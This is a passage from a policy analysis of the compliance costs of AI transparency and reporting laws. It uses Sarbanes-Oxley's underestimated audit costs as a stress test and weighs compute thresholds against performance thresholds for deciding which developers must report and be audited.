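At the prices assumed for the reference developer, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million. A project that can raise that much can probably afford someone to handle the reporting. Compliance costs are a greater concern at the EU's threshold of 10^25, where a run costs about $22 million. Most of the state duties avoid this problem by applying only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, but they therefore miss well-funded start-ups whose revenue is below the threshold.

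### How early estimates fared under Sarbanes-Oxley

Nobody has yet published before-and-after costs for an AI transparency law, but US accounting rules offer a comparison. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the internal controls that keep their financial reports accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also check the controls.

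In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the managers' assessment would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year, excluding auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, later surveyed 217 companies about their first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million. Without auditors' fees, the average was about $3.06 million, or 34 times the SEC's estimate.

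The comparison exaggerates the error, because the surveyed companies were much larger than the average listed company and the first-year cost included set-up. The association's earlier survey is a fairer test. In mid-2004, a few months before the deadline, companies already doing the work expected the first year to cost $3.14 million. The actual cost was 39% higher.

By the third year, the survey average had fallen to $2.9 million, a third less than in the first year and slightly below the original forecast. Companies had finished setting up, and auditors had become more familiar with the work. In 2007, regulators also replaced the auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the most serious risks. An SEC study found that the average cost fell by another 19% after those reforms, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

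The SEC published its estimate before regulators wrote the first auditing standard, which auditors then applied strictly. AI laws are at a similar stage, since California hasn't decided how much detail it expects and Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The 39% overrun is a reasonable warning for a company's own first-year budget, while the factor of 34 is a severe stress test. Multiplying the estimated cost of the 2024 federal reporting rule by 34 raises it from $50,000 to $1.7 million per company, or 0.017% of the reference developer's compute spending. The same factor raises the cost of the three state laws to $15 million, or 0.15%. A frontier developer could still afford the paperwork after an error of that size, but a company with $20 million in revenue could not.

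Sarbanes-Oxley burdened small companies disproportionately. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 the median company worth less than $75 million paid 1.14% of its revenue in audit fees, compared with 0.13% for companies worth over $1 billion. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the outside audit of their controls, though their managers must still assess those controls themselves. An AI law could similarly require reports from every developer above a compute threshold but audit only those with substantial revenue.

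### Low-cost rules and the case against compute thresholds

IFP proposes five criteria for AI policies that governments adopt before they know how serious the risks are. The policies should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. They shouldn't disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

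Unlike the break-even approach, the low-cost criterion doesn't require a lawmaker to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The lawmaker instead considers the net loss from the rule if that chance turned out to be zero. For the $50 million law, the loss would be at most $50 million a year, less whatever the reports were worth to customers, investors and security teams. For the $2.5 billion regime, it would be 50 times as much. The weakness of this approach is that a useless rule can pass if it costs little.

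The criterion about cautious companies supports making some disclosures compulsory. Anthropic attracted bad headlines for reporting 11 months without filters, while a rival with the same gap could avoid them by not reporting it. If the law required every frontier developer to report such failures, a company that was honest about them would be at less of a disadvantage.

The Center for Data Innovation accepts that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry, but considers compute a poor measure of risk. Some models that use a lot of compute may be harmless, while others that use less may perform better and be more dangerous. It therefore proposed performance thresholds for the 2024 rule.

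This objection matters more for an expensive rule than for a cheap one. Suppose the annual risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 1%, and a compute threshold covers only the models responsible for half of that risk. To justify its cost, the $50 million law then has to remove 1% of the risk from the models it covers, rather than the 0.5% needed if it covered all the risk. For the $2.5 billion regime, the requirement rises from 25% to 50%. Supporters of the law can easily accept the doubled requirement, but supporters of the regime may not.

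Performance thresholds require testing models, which could cost more than a short report. Testing makes more sense when it determines which models need a $14 million audit or a check that slows every chip. A regulator could therefore use compute to decide which developers file reports, and test results to decide which of those need an expensive audit. The regulator would still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, unless it could also apply the rules to a smaller developer when there was specific evidence of danger.
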